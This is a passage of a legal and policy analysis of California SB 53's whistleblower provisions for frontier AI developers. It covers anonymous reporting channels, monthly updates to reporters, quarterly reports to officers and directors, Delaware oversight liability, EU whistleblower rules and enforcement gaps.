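The case for an anonymous channel is that it encourages people to speak who would otherwise stay silent, but the experimental evidence for this is mixed. In *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts* (2007), Kaplan and Schultz gave descriptions of three workplace problems to 90 evening MBA students, who averaged more than eight years' work experience. Half the design offered two ways to report, to management or to the internal audit department, and both required the reporter's name. The other half added an anonymous hotline run by an independent company with a strong reputation for protecting privacy. The students rated how likely they were to use each route, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

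Kaplan and Schultz analyzed responses from the 73 students who correctly answered a comprehension question. Adding the hotline reduced the average intention to report to management from 5.6 to 4.8, and to internal audit from 4.8 to about 4.0. The average for the hotline was 4.1. Students offered the hotline did see it as safer, rating the personal cost of reporting anonymously at 3.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.6 for reporting under their own name.

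Kaplan and Schultz suggested from these results that the hotline had lowered reporting intentions across all channels. The results show that each named route became less attractive, but they don't establish a fall in total reporting, because the students did not say whether they would report through at least one route. Suppose 6 in 10 employees would tell a manager when there is no hotline, while with one, 5 in 10 would tell a manager and 4 in 10 would use the hotline. Between 5 and 9 in 10 would then report somehow, depending on how much the two groups overlap, so total reporting could have fallen slightly or risen a lot.

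The results also varied with the kind of problem. In two cases, an employee discovered apparent fraud by their own boss, and students offered a hotline were about as willing to use it as students without one were to tell management. In the third, a computer support worker overheard outside consultants describing terrible test results, and the consultants' manager then told him the results were great. Average willingness to report in that case was 5.8 for telling management and 2.6 for using the hotline.

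The third case looks most like an AI safety concern because it involves test results that somebody may be misrepresenting. But the people under suspicion were outsiders, and the worker had little to fear from telling his own manager. An evaluator who thinks her manager dropped a test is in a situation more like the first two cases. The hotline is probably most useful to her when she suspects the people she would normally tell.

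Confidentiality may be enough for many people to report wrongdoing. In a survey of 122 auditors at public accounting firms, respondents were significantly less likely to report if doing so would disclose their identity, but their answers did not differ significantly between reporting anonymously and having the firm protect their identity. They were also more willing to report if they trusted the firm to investigate and act. If AI company staff respond similarly, a confidential channel might work almost as well as an anonymous one for employees who cannot realistically remain anonymous, which makes SB 53's lack of a confidentiality rule a serious omission.

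These studies measure what people say they would do in imagined situations, and neither involved AI workers. Kaplan and Schultz acknowledge that fear and anger probably play a smaller part in an experiment than in real life. An employee may not act as she predicted on a questionnaire when her job, her equity and a product launch are at stake.

### Whether investigators believe anonymous reports

Anonymity might reduce the chance that the company acts on a report. The whistleblowing researchers Near and Miceli, whose 1995 model Kaplan and Schultz partly tested, gave two reasons. People may doubt an accuser who will not face the accused, and investigators cannot ask an unknown source for missing information. The message box largely solves the problem of missing information if the reporter keeps logging in, but it does not reduce doubts about the accuser.

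Heads of internal audit seem to trust anonymous reports less. For *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (2008), Guthrie gave 47 of them and 47 of their deputies a case describing an allegation of false financial reporting. Some read that the allegation came from an anonymous source, and others that it came from a named one. The case also varied in whether the alleged wrongdoers had found a way around the company's controls or had exploited serious weaknesses in them, which might embarrass the auditors who had previously checked those controls.

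The participants rated the anonymous report as less credible, but the resources they assigned to investigating it did not differ significantly. Their comments suggested they had deliberately set aside their doubts. This is encouraging, but auditors answering a questionnaire may say what they think a conscientious auditor should say, and the group may have been too small to show a modest difference.

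In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), 79 participants again found anonymous reports less credible. The paper has the same design as the earlier experiment and seems to be a later version of it rather than an independent replication. In the 2012 paper, participants assigned more resources to allegations involving weak controls, even though they found them less credible, while Guthrie's earlier summary reported no significant effect on resources. The finding on credibility therefore looks firmer than the findings on resources.

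A better-known result on company directors is unusable because the journal retracted the paper in 2015. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members supposedly found anonymous allegations less credible and devoted fewer resources to them. According to the retraction notice by Hunton and Rose, Hunton had generated the data and did not provide evidence that they were valid. His former university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his coauthors' knowledge. Rose told Retraction Watch that he had asked for the retraction himself (*Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction*, 2015).

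The retraction also undermines part of Guthrie's interpretation. She had adapted her case from an earlier version of the Hunton and Rose study, and she compared her auditors with its directors to suggest that directors might be less diligent about anonymous reports than internal auditors. That comparison depends on Hunton's data, although her own data do not. Directors may still discount anonymous reports, but the retracted experiment cannot show that they do.

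If directors do discount anonymous reports, a company could try an inexpensive remedy. An article in the Journal of Accountancy recommends giving the audit committee a list of all whistleblowing allegations and a summary of each investigation's findings, without showing which allegations were anonymous. The article advises companies not to withhold anything if directors ask for details, but directors would at least read the findings before learning whether the reporter had given a name.

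## The monthly update to the person who reported

Suppose the biosecurity evaluator has reported the missing test and kept her report key. Under section 1107.1(e)(1), the company must give her a monthly update on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. She can read the updates in the hotline's message box without giving her name.

The company must send the person who reported an update every month, even if it has done nothing, and an honest update would state that. But the duty covers only actions "taken", so a company that plans to withdraw the model next month need not mention the plan.

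The Legislature did not require several things that a reporter might expect:

- an acknowledgement, so the first message may arrive a month after the report;
- a deadline for finishing the investigation;
- reasons for closing a case;
- a way to have someone else review the outcome;
- an impartial investigator.

The most serious omission in section 1107.1(e) is probably a requirement that the investigator be impartial. The section does not expressly stop an officer accused in a report from running the investigation or drafting the updates. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may stay silent if the channel belongs to an executive who could be the subject of a report.

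The requirement that the process be "reasonable" may fill some of these gaps. SB 53 does not expressly require the company to investigate, but a process that never looked into reports would hardly be reasonable. An employee could argue that a process that let an accused manager investigate himself would also be unreasonable. The argument is weaker for a right to a review, because a company can investigate carefully without offering one.

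SB 53 also sets no date on which the updates end. Read literally, it would require the company to write to the evaluator every month indefinitely, but a court is unlikely to insist on that. The more natural reading is that the updates continue until the company has finished investigating and has told her about its last action in response. If it closes the case in July and introduces a new release procedure in response in September, it should tell her about the procedure. A company could argue instead that the duty ends when it closes the case. Since it need not give reasons, that reading would let it close an awkward case after a month and stop writing.

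### One report over five months

Suppose the evaluator files her report on 10 March 2026, and the company investigates properly. It finds that nobody ran the test, then runs it late and changes its release procedure. Here are two ways it could describe these events to her.

| Date | A compliant but nearly empty update | A useful update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | We are investigating. We have taken no action yet. | A compliance officer from outside the product and evaluation teams opened the case on 16 March. She found no record of the test and will interview the release managers by 30 April. Could the test have run under another name? |
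| 10 May | We are still investigating. We have begun further testing. | Nobody ran the test before release. We started it on 4 May and expect results on 22 May. Until then, the model will refuse detailed questions about pathogens. |
| 10 June | We are still investigating. The further testing is complete. | The model scored below the danger threshold in our framework, so we lifted the restriction on 25 May. We are still finding out why the release went ahead. |
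| 10 July | We are still investigating. We have changed a procedure. | The release team relied on a result from an earlier version of the model. Since 1 July, our release software has required a result for the exact version. |
| 10 August | We have closed the investigation. | We closed the case on 3 August. You were right that we did not follow our framework. We cannot discuss any discipline. You can ask a board committee to review our findings, and you can contact the Attorney General at any time. |

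The short updates are all true and arguably satisfy section 1107.1(e). But after five months, the evaluator still does not know whether the "further testing" was the test she reported, whether the model passed, or whether the company accepts that it broke the law. The company could have run an unrelated test and closed the file without her knowing. An even vaguer message, such as "we have taken appropriate action", would probably not satisfy the duty, because it leaves out what the company did.

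The useful updates also help the company. If the evaluator knows that the test was registered under another name, her answer to the April question could save weeks of work. But the August update admits a violation, and she could take it to the Attorney General, so a company's lawyers might well prefer the short version.

SB 53's ban on false statements could push them the same way. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the ban covers what a large developer says about its compliance with its own framework, and it is not limited to public statements. If the company falsely told the evaluator that the test had taken place, the update could itself violate the Transparency Act, unless the company made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The ban gives her some protection against lies, but it also gives a cautious lawyer another reason to write "we are still investigating".

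### What a company may have to leave out

Even a good update should leave some information out. If the company disciplines the manager who approved the release, he has a fair claim to privacy about it. The evaluator needs to know that the release procedure has changed, and the company can tell her that without disclosing his punishment.

Legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a company and its lawyers out of court, is a harder problem. If lawyers ran the investigation, sending their conclusions to the reporter could jeopardize that protection. But privilege does not ordinarily cover the underlying facts, so the company could tell her that nobody ran the test without sharing its lawyers' view of whether this was illegal. A lawyer would therefore be more likely to cut the August admission than anything in the May update.

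Security matters because the company does not know who will read its update. The evaluator may not have permission to see other teams' results, and someone else may have obtained her key, so it would be reckless to explain exactly how to get the model to answer questions about pathogens.

Section 1107.1(e) contains no exception for trade secrets or security information. SB 53 lets developers redact both from the documents they publish, but the monthly updates are not published. In practice a company hardly needs an exception, because the word "status" is loose enough to let it leave out sensitive details. Protecting those details does not justify withholding when the investigation began, whether somebody has checked the test records, or when the company expects to finish.

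### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets several requirements that SB 53 does not. It establishes minimum standards that member states must write into national law, and it covers companies with 50 or more workers. Under Article 9, a company must acknowledge a report within seven days, designate an impartial person or department to follow up and stay in contact with the reporter, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Article 5 defines feedback as information on the action the company has taken or plans to take and the grounds for it.

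If the evaluator had reported under these rules on 10 March, the company would have had to acknowledge her report by 17 March and give her feedback by 17 June. Under SB 53, she would have received three updates by then, though possibly without any reasons.

A European company can also send an empty message. In the Directive's preamble, the European Union (2019) accepts that a company may still be deciding what to do after three months, in which case it should tell the reporter so and explain what further feedback to expect. The preamble also calls for reporters to learn the outcome "in all cases", but Article 9 sets no date for a second message. In at least one member state, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, a reporter can ask in writing for more feedback every three months until the company closes the report.

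SB 53 is stronger than the Directive on anonymity in one respect. The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept and follow up on anonymous reports, so in some countries the evaluator might have to give her name to be sure of a reply. If she did, Article 16 would forbid the company to reveal her identity, or details that pointed to her, to anyone but authorized staff without her consent. SB 53 has no such rule for companies. The Directive also covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, including conduct that defeats the purpose of those laws, whereas a covered employee in California can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

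Article 15 of the Directive also protects some people who go public. Usually, the reporter must have gone to a public authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and the authority must have failed to take appropriate action in time. Authorities normally have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. A reporter may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. SB 53 has no equivalent, even when the company and the Attorney General have both done nothing.

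The Directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026 under the Act's Article 87, which is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. Before that date, the European Commission warned that protection against retaliation would not automatically apply to reports of such breaches, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in 2026, but the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps the August date for Article 87.

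National laws may not yet give reporters everything the Directive promises. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) found in April that all 27 member states had passed laws to implement it, but judged none fully compliant.

People who work with AI developers can also report breaches of the AI Act directly to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an inbox where they can follow progress and answer questions anonymously. According to eucrim, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it has authority over the case. A Californian evaluator should be careful about relying on this route, because section 1107.1(a) protects reports to the Attorney General or "a federal authority" and does not mention foreign authorities.

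### Whether feedback changes what reporters do

European Union legislators justify feedback partly by its effects, claiming in the preamble that keeping reporters informed builds trust in the system and makes unnecessary repeat reports and public disclosures less likely. They also say that doubt about whether reporting works is one of the main things that discourage potential whistleblowers. These claims are plausible, but the preamble gives no data for them.

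The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) makes a similar argument in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. It criticizes the working group Newsom appointed for not recommending any timelines for replying to reporters. AIWI argues that many whistleblowers act from a sense of moral duty and that leaving them "up in the air" may drive them to go public. But the paper does not compare reporters who received feedback with those who did not.

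In the survey of 122 auditors, those who trusted their firm more tended to be more willing to report. This is some indirect support for the monthly update, which might encourage more reports if it convinces employees that the company investigates and acts. But the survey did not test whether updates create that trust, and an empty update could well reduce it.

A fall in public disclosures would also be hard to interpret. It might mean that companies were fixing problems and employees had no reason to go public, or equally that regular, polite messages had persuaded people to wait while nothing changed. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what happened to the problems as well as what the reporters did.

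Official statistics will not provide this. The Directive calls for member states to submit figures on reports to public authorities, but not on reports inside companies. The California Attorney General's yearly account will likewise cover only reports that reach that office. Companies hold the most useful records, including how often reporters log in again after an update, but SB 53 does not require them to publish these records.

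### Grounds for going outside, or a reason to wait

The Institute for Law & AI sees the monthly update as an advantage for employees because it reassures them that the company takes their concern seriously and lets them follow up, externally if necessary, when the response is inadequate. On this view, the evaluator builds up a dated record of what the company knew and did. The May update confirming that nobody ran the test would give her much stronger grounds for going to the Attorney General than she had in March.

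Even a missing update could be useful to the employee who reported. Failing to send one breaches the Labor Code rather than the Transparency Act, so section 1107.1(a) would not protect a complaint about the missing update alone. The general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, should protect such a complaint, and SB 53 expressly preserves employees' rights under that statute.

The updates could also keep her waiting. In April the company has only just started, in May it is running tests, and in June it seems close to finishing, so each update gives her a reason to wait another month. Meanwhile, the public is using a model that nobody tested properly before release. A European reporter at least has a date by which the company must give her an explanation. An update may also weaken her position, because if the company convincingly tells her that the model has now passed, she will find it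 harder to show reasonable cause to believe that a danger remains. She could still report the original breach of the framework.

Some employees may not report outside the company, however poor the updates are. The AI Whistleblower Initiative reports from preliminary survey results that "extremely low percentages" of AI company insiders trust the government to handle reports quickly and knowledgeably, but it does not give the percentages. One respondent would not currently approach a regulator without knowing the right person or agency to contact. Including the Attorney General's contact details in the update would remove that obstacle at almost no cost to the company.

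The text of SB 53 favors the Institute's view, because a covered employee may go to the Attorney General on the first day, without waiting for an update. In practice, the outcome will depend on what companies write. An employee can set the missing deadline herself by deciding, on the day she reports, what she needs to hear and by when. If she reports that a test was skipped, two updates seem enough, since checking should take days rather than months. If the danger is imminent, she should not wait for the first update.

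## The quarterly report to officers and directors

Besides writing back to the evaluator every month, her company must report to its own leaders. Section 1107.1(e)(2) requires a large frontier developer to share "the disclosures and responses" from its channel with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. Officers are the senior executives who run the company day to day. Directors sit on the board, which oversees the company and can replace its chief executive. Most outside directors rarely meet an evaluator, so the quarterly report may be the only way her warning reaches them.

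### What the company must share

Luskin restates the duty correctly, but two law firms make it sound weaker than it is. Greenberg Traurig tells employers to share "summaries" of disclosures and responses, while Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) describes "quarterly briefings to officers or directors". The provision uses neither word, and it has "and" where Kilpatrick Townsend has "or". The staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection omits the quarterly duty from its list of the bill's provisions.

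These differences affect what directors learn. Whoever writes a summary decides what to include. "One planned evaluation took place after release, and the model passed" would accurately summarize the evaluator's case, but a director reading it would not know that the evaluation concerned pathogens or that the company's own framework had required it. A briefing can be oral and leave no record. And if telling either officers or directors were enough, executives could comply by telling one another without informing the board.

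The Legislature did not write "all officers and directors", so a company might claim that it can choose a few of each. The exception for accused leaders makes that reading unlikely, because a company that could choose its recipients would have little need for an exception that lets it withhold a report from the accused person.

Each additional person who reads the full text might recognize the evaluator. A summary would hide her better, but the sensible compromise is to share the report itself with the identifying details removed. A company can defend this under the law, because the same subdivision requires a process that lets her report anonymously.

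SB 53 does not specify how long a company must keep the reports. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to keep them for at least seven years and to share "each disclosure and response". The omission from SB 53 is odd, because a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the unredacted version for five years.

### When the report accuses a leader

If the evaluator writes that the chief product officer ordered her team to skip the test, section 1107.1(e)(2)(B) no longer requires the company to share the report with him. The company must still share it with every other officer and director.

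SB 53 withholds a report from an officer or director only if the reporter alleges wrongdoing by that person. If an evaluator writes only that nobody ran a test, the chief product officer will receive a copy even if he made the decision to skip it. SB 1047 had a wider exception, which left out any officer or director whose "acts or omissions" the report implicated. That wording would have excluded him even if the evaluator did not know his role. SB 53 relies on the reporter to identify who was responsible, which she often cannot find out.

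An employee may be able to name the person responsible after her first report. The exception covers wrongdoing that a covered employee alleges "in a disclosure or response", which suggests that it also covers an accusation she makes when answering an investigator. If she learns in April who dropped the test, she should add his name before the company next shares its reports.

Even then, the exception only releases the company from its duty to tell him. The chief executive could still forward him the report, or another officer could mention it to him, without breaching section 1107.1(e). If he then punished her, she would have to rely on the ban on retaliation.

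The exception is even less effective when the accused person runs the channel. A chief compliance officer who opens every report will read an accusation against herself on the day it arrives, even if she is left out of the quarterly report. She may also draft the company's response, in which case the other leaders would read her defense as the company's findings. A company can avoid this by having at least two people from different departments receive each report.

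The exception could free a company from sharing a report with anyone if the report accuses every officer and director. For example, a company might have seven directors and five officers, with the chief executive serving as both, for eleven people in total. The evaluator reports that the board voted unanimously to release the model without the test. Read literally, the exception removes all seven directors, so the company must share the report only with the four remaining officers, all of whom work for the chief executive. If the evaluator accuses those four as well, the company need not share the report with anyone.

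A court construing the act liberally would probably avoid that result. It could hold that a complaint about "leadership" does not allege wrongdoing by any particular officer or director, so the company must share it with all of them. An employee can reduce the risk by describing the decision and naming only the people she has evidence against. If she thinks everyone at the top is responsible, reporting to the Attorney General is better than using the channel.

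### How long the board may wait

SB 53 does not define "quarter". If sharing reports once in each calendar quarter is enough, a company could share them with directors on 1 January and then not again until 30 June. A report filed on 2 January would reach directors 179 days later. By then, the person who filed it would have received five monthly updates on the company's response.

This is an interpretation of the text, and no court appears to have considered the question. Under a stricter reading, no more than three months may pass between one sharing and the next, so the same report would have to reach directors by 1 April, after 89 days. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the duty better, but the wording gives the looser one some support. The Legislature wrote "at least once each quarter" here, but "every three months" when it set the default schedule for sending risk summaries to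 the Office of Emergency Services.

The delay could matter in the evaluator's case. She filed her report on 10 March. If the company had shared its first-quarter reports on 9 March, it could wait until 30 June to share hers, 112 days after she filed it. In the example of useful updates, the company had by then tested the model and lifted the temporary restriction. The directors would have learned that the public was using an untested model only after the executives had dealt with the problem. If the test had gone badly, the directors would have had no part in deciding whether to withdraw the model, unless somebody chose to tell them earlier.

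The state might learn of a critical safety incident before the company's directors do, because the company must notify the state within 15 days but, on the looser reading, has almost six months to tell its directors. The quarterly duty is a minimum, so a company can send urgent reports to its board on the day they arrive, and it would be reckless not to.

### What a warning does to a director

SB 53 requires the company to share reports with its leaders but does not require those leaders to discuss or act on them. The legal pressure to act comes mainly from company law. In the United States, the state where a company is incorporated sets the duties of its directors, and for many large companies that state is Delaware.

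Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, named for a 1996 case, directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee their company. Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the shareholders must show that the directors either "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or had such a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Both routes require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. According to the law firm Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), the directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or have ignored red flags. The judge in the Boeing case repeated an old description of this type of claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

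Claims about safety have nevertheless done better since the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's suit against the directors, but the Supreme Court revived it. According to Mondaq's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight*, the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule, "such as quarterly or biannually", for considering food safety. Managers had received worrying reports, but the board's minutes did not show that the managers had passed these on to the board.

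Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations and decided whether to mention food safety. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* explains that the court thought this inadequate for a risk so central to the business. Directors have wide discretion over the design of a monitoring system, but they must make a good-faith effort to have one.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two 737 MAX airliners crashed. It let shareholders pursue most of their claims that directors had failed to set up safety oversight before the first crash and had then ignored that crash as a red flag. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware Chancery Court Finds Boeing Board Oversight Allegations Satisfy Caremark Standards* notes that the board allegedly had no way to receive internal safety complaints until after the second crash. The judge was deciding whether the suit could continue,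 so she had to accept the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the suit, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

A board that receives the quarterly reports SB 53 requires can hardly have "utterly failed" to set up a reporting system, at least for the dangers the channel covers. But a director who has received a warning can no longer claim not to have known about it.

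Suppose the directors receive the evaluator's report in June, and the minutes record no discussion. In September they receive another report, about a second model that the company released without a biosecurity test, and again they do nothing. In November somebody uses the second model to make a pathogen. Shareholders would have a serious argument that the directors consciously ignored red flags. If the directors had asked for an investigation in June, ordered a fix and checked in September whether it had worked, they would probably avoid liability even if the fix had failed.

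Officers who receive the report may also be liable if they ignore it. In a 2023 decision about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The company's head of human resources had allegedly ignored warnings of sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers the area they manage, though they may have to pass on a sufficiently alarming warning about another area. A head of safety who ignored the evaluator's report would therefore be at greater legal risk than a head of marketing who did the same. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

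*Officer Exculpation Under Delaware Law*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, describes how Delaware companies can excuse officers from paying damages for some careless decisions. This protection does not cover bad faith, so it would not help an officer who deliberately ignored a report.

### Where the Delaware duties run out

Delaware judges have been more willing to let oversight claims proceed over breaches of law than over bad business risks. SB 53 therefore matters beyond its requirement to share reports with officers and directors. A developer that skips a test promised in its framework now violates the Transparency Act, so a report about the missing test warns directors of illegal conduct. A report about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law gives shareholders a weaker case, although they could argue that a model's safety is as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice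 cream maker.

Oversight suits also concern harm to the company, so the families of people killed by a pathogen would have to sue under other laws. If a danger never leads to a disaster, the company may have lost too little for anyone to bother suing its directors, even if they ignored repeated warnings.

Shareholders must also be able to find the warning. In the Boeing case, they relied on internal documents obtained under section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets shareholders inspect certain records. Delaware amended that section in March 2025 (Glassman, *Delaware SB 154*). The list of records now includes board minutes and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. A quarterly report that the board received and ignored may not be on the list, because the board took no action. The minutes may or may not mention it.

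### Which developers Delaware law covers

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. xAI is incorporated in Nevada, where the law is generally more protective of directors. Among the other large companies that may have to run a channel, Google's parent, Alphabet, is incorporated in Delaware and Microsoft in Washington. Latham & Watkins' *California Court Adopts the Caremark Standard for Oversight Claims* (2023) reports that a California court applied Delaware's *Caremark* standard to directors and officers of California companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic remain under Delaware law even though their headquarters are in San Francisco.

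Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. A director therefore cannot easily claim that a duty to maximize profit forced the board to release an untested model. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and at an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. This status gives directors more freedom to act on a report but adds little to the penalty for ignoring one.

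The directors of OpenAI's business face a stricter rule under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. In decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns.

A safety committee can make it easier for a board to act on reports. A few directors who understand evaluations can question the investigators, while a full board might spend five minutes on the same report. Having a committee also helps show that the board tried to oversee safety, and the lack of one counted against Blue Bell's directors. But committee members would find it especially hard to explain why they ignored a warning.

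Some of the people best placed to respond may not be entitled to the report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model, belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. When OpenAI restructured, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but only observed meetings of the business's board. If the business is the "large frontier developer", SB 53 does not guarantee him a copy, and his access would depend on his rights as an observer. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors, are in a similar position because they are neither officers nor directors. Both companies could solve this by sending these people the report.

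### A record that leaders cannot disown

The main argument for the quarterly duty is that it creates evidence. After a disaster, executives and directors often claim that nobody told them. A dated report with a list of recipients makes that claim very hard to defend, and leaders who know this have a reason to ask questions before anything goes wrong. The Institute for Law & AI considers the report the most important feature of the channel, because it gives the board an accurate picture of employees' concerns and lets it check how well the channel is working. A director who sees that an investigation has made no progress in two successive quarters can ask why.

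The record also protects directors who do their job. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) reports that the judge in the Boeing case thought it reasonable to infer that helpful evidence missing from the company's documents did not exist. Boards therefore have good reason to write down their questions and the answers they receive.

The most serious objection is that executives may control what directors read. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that outside directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. He cites the dispute at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information from them. Most of the directors who dismissed him then left. Schuett cautions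 that many details were not public, and the dispute did not depend on an anonymous report. But it shows that a board with the formal power to dismiss its chief executive may not trust what he tells it.

SB 53 does not state who must compile the quarterly report, so the executives whose decisions employees are questioning may do it. They could comply while making the evaluator's warning easy to miss. For example, they could put it on page 180 of a 200-page file, behind complaints about expenses and office temperatures, and attach a memo calling the warning a misunderstanding. An outside director with two days to read the file might never get that far. The executives could also classify the warning as an ordinary personnel complaint and then claim that it falls outside the process SB 53 requires.

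These tactics carry some risk, because the report would still be in the file and a court could ask who had buried it. But a court would ask only after the harm had occurred and somebody had sued. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and can also receive whistleblowers' concerns. He admits that senior managers sometimes influence such teams informally. When he wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have such a team.

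A simpler fix is to bypass executives. The hotline vendor could send each report to two or three outside directors at the same time as the investigators, leaving out any director the report accuses. The company would still send the full quarterly report to everyone else. The outside directors would then know what had been reported before they read management's account, and could check whether it left anything out.

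## Who can check or enforce the channel duties from outside

Suppose the evaluator's company stops sending her updates after April and leaves her report out of the file it gives its directors, and a rival developer never sets up a channel. Both companies have broken section 1107.1(e), but SB 53 sets no specific penalty for doing so.

### Why the $1 million penalty does not apply directly

SB 53's main penalty is in the Transparency Act. In AGORA's text of the law, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes a banned false statement or fails to publish or transmit a required document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

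The required documents are those that "this chapter" of the Business and Professions Code calls for. The quarterly file for directors and the monthly update are not among them, because the duties to provide them are in the Labor Code, as is the duty to provide the channel itself.

### What an employee can ask a court to do

Section 1107.1(f) lets a court award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins an action "for a violation of this section". The channel duties are in that section, so an employee can argue that she may sue over a missing channel as well as over retaliation. But the Legislature never said outright that she could, and the section's burden-of-proof rules make sense only for retaliation.

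Law firms and legal publishers do not settle whether employees can sue to enforce the channel duties. Greenberg Traurig mentions employee suits only over retaliation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a private right of action for whistleblowers, but it wrongly applies the channel duty to all frontier developers. Employees probably have the better argument, because the Legislature could have limited attorney's fees to violations of subdivision (a), which bans retaliation, and it told courts to construe the act liberally.

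If she can sue, her most useful remedy is an injunction, a court order that tells the company what to do. A covered employee who has started a civil action or an administrative proceeding can ask for a temporary or preliminary injunction, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred. The order stays in force while the company appeals. A judge could therefore make the rival developer open a channel long before a trial.

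Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says whistleblowers can obtain only injunctions and attorney's fees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an employee who suffers retaliation can also claim damages, which seems right, because SB 53 preserves remedies available under other laws. The disagreement hardly matters for the channel duties, because an employee would struggle to put a dollar value on the harm from not receiving an update.

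The greater difficulty is finding somebody willing to sue. Any covered employee at the rival developer could complain that the company has no channel, even without having reported anything. Only the evaluator can complain about her missing updates, and she would normally have to identify herself to the company to do so.

### Penalties under the Labor Code

The Institute puts the penalty for breaching whistleblower protections at up to $10,000 per violation and calls it meagre. At a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that can count as large, that is about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The Transparency Act's maximum of $1 million is about seventeen and a half hours.

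Even the $10,000 penalty probably would not apply to a company that never builds a channel. The Institute takes the figure from section 1102.5(f) of the general whistleblower statute, which sets the penalty for violating section 1102.5, for example by retaliating against an employee who reports a breach of the law.

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) might produce a larger sum. It lets employees sue on the state's behalf for Labor Code penalties after giving the state's labor agency a chance to act. Where the code sets no penalty, PAGA sets one, normally $100 per affected employee per pay period. The state receives 65% of the money and the employees share the rest.

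If the rival developer has 300 covered employees and pays them twice a month, a year without a channel could cost it $720,000, at $100 per employee per pay period (300 × 24 × $100). The evaluator's company would owe $2,400 for ignoring her for a year (24 × $100), because she is the only person whose updates are missing.

There are several reasons to doubt that an employee would collect these amounts:

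- PAGA excludes violations of notice and posting requirements. That rules out claims over a missing notice of rights, and a company could argue that the monthly update is a type of notice too.
- An employer can avoid a suit over some violations by fixing them soon after it receives a complaint.
- Courts must reduce the penalties for employers that took reasonable steps to comply.

No court appears to have decided whether PAGA applies to section 1107.1(e). If it does, employees may benefit more from the company's chance to fix the violation than from the money, because a company that opened a channel within weeks to avoid a lawsuit would have given them what the law requires.

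### Enforcing the channel through the safety framework

The Transparency Act may indirectly cover the channel. A large developer's published framework must describe its approach to "instituting internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out its safety processes. A channel for staff to report skipped tests is an obvious example, though the Legislature did not list it. If the company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

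Whether this works depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If the framework promises staff anonymous reporting and monthly updates, the company broke that promise when it stopped writing to the evaluator. If it refers only to "appropriate governance", the Attorney General would struggle to argue that a missing update violated it.

A specific promise in the framework also gives employees more protection. If the framework promises updates, a complaint about a missed one would allege a breach of the Transparency Act. Section 1107.1(a) would then cover the complaint if the employee had reasonable cause and took it to one of the listed recipients. A company could also face a penalty for falsely claiming that its channel was working.

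The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will leave the channel out of the framework, since mentioning it creates a risk of million-dollar penalties. A company that has already mentioned the channel can delete the promise. If the change is material, though, the company must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, which gives outsiders a chance to notice.

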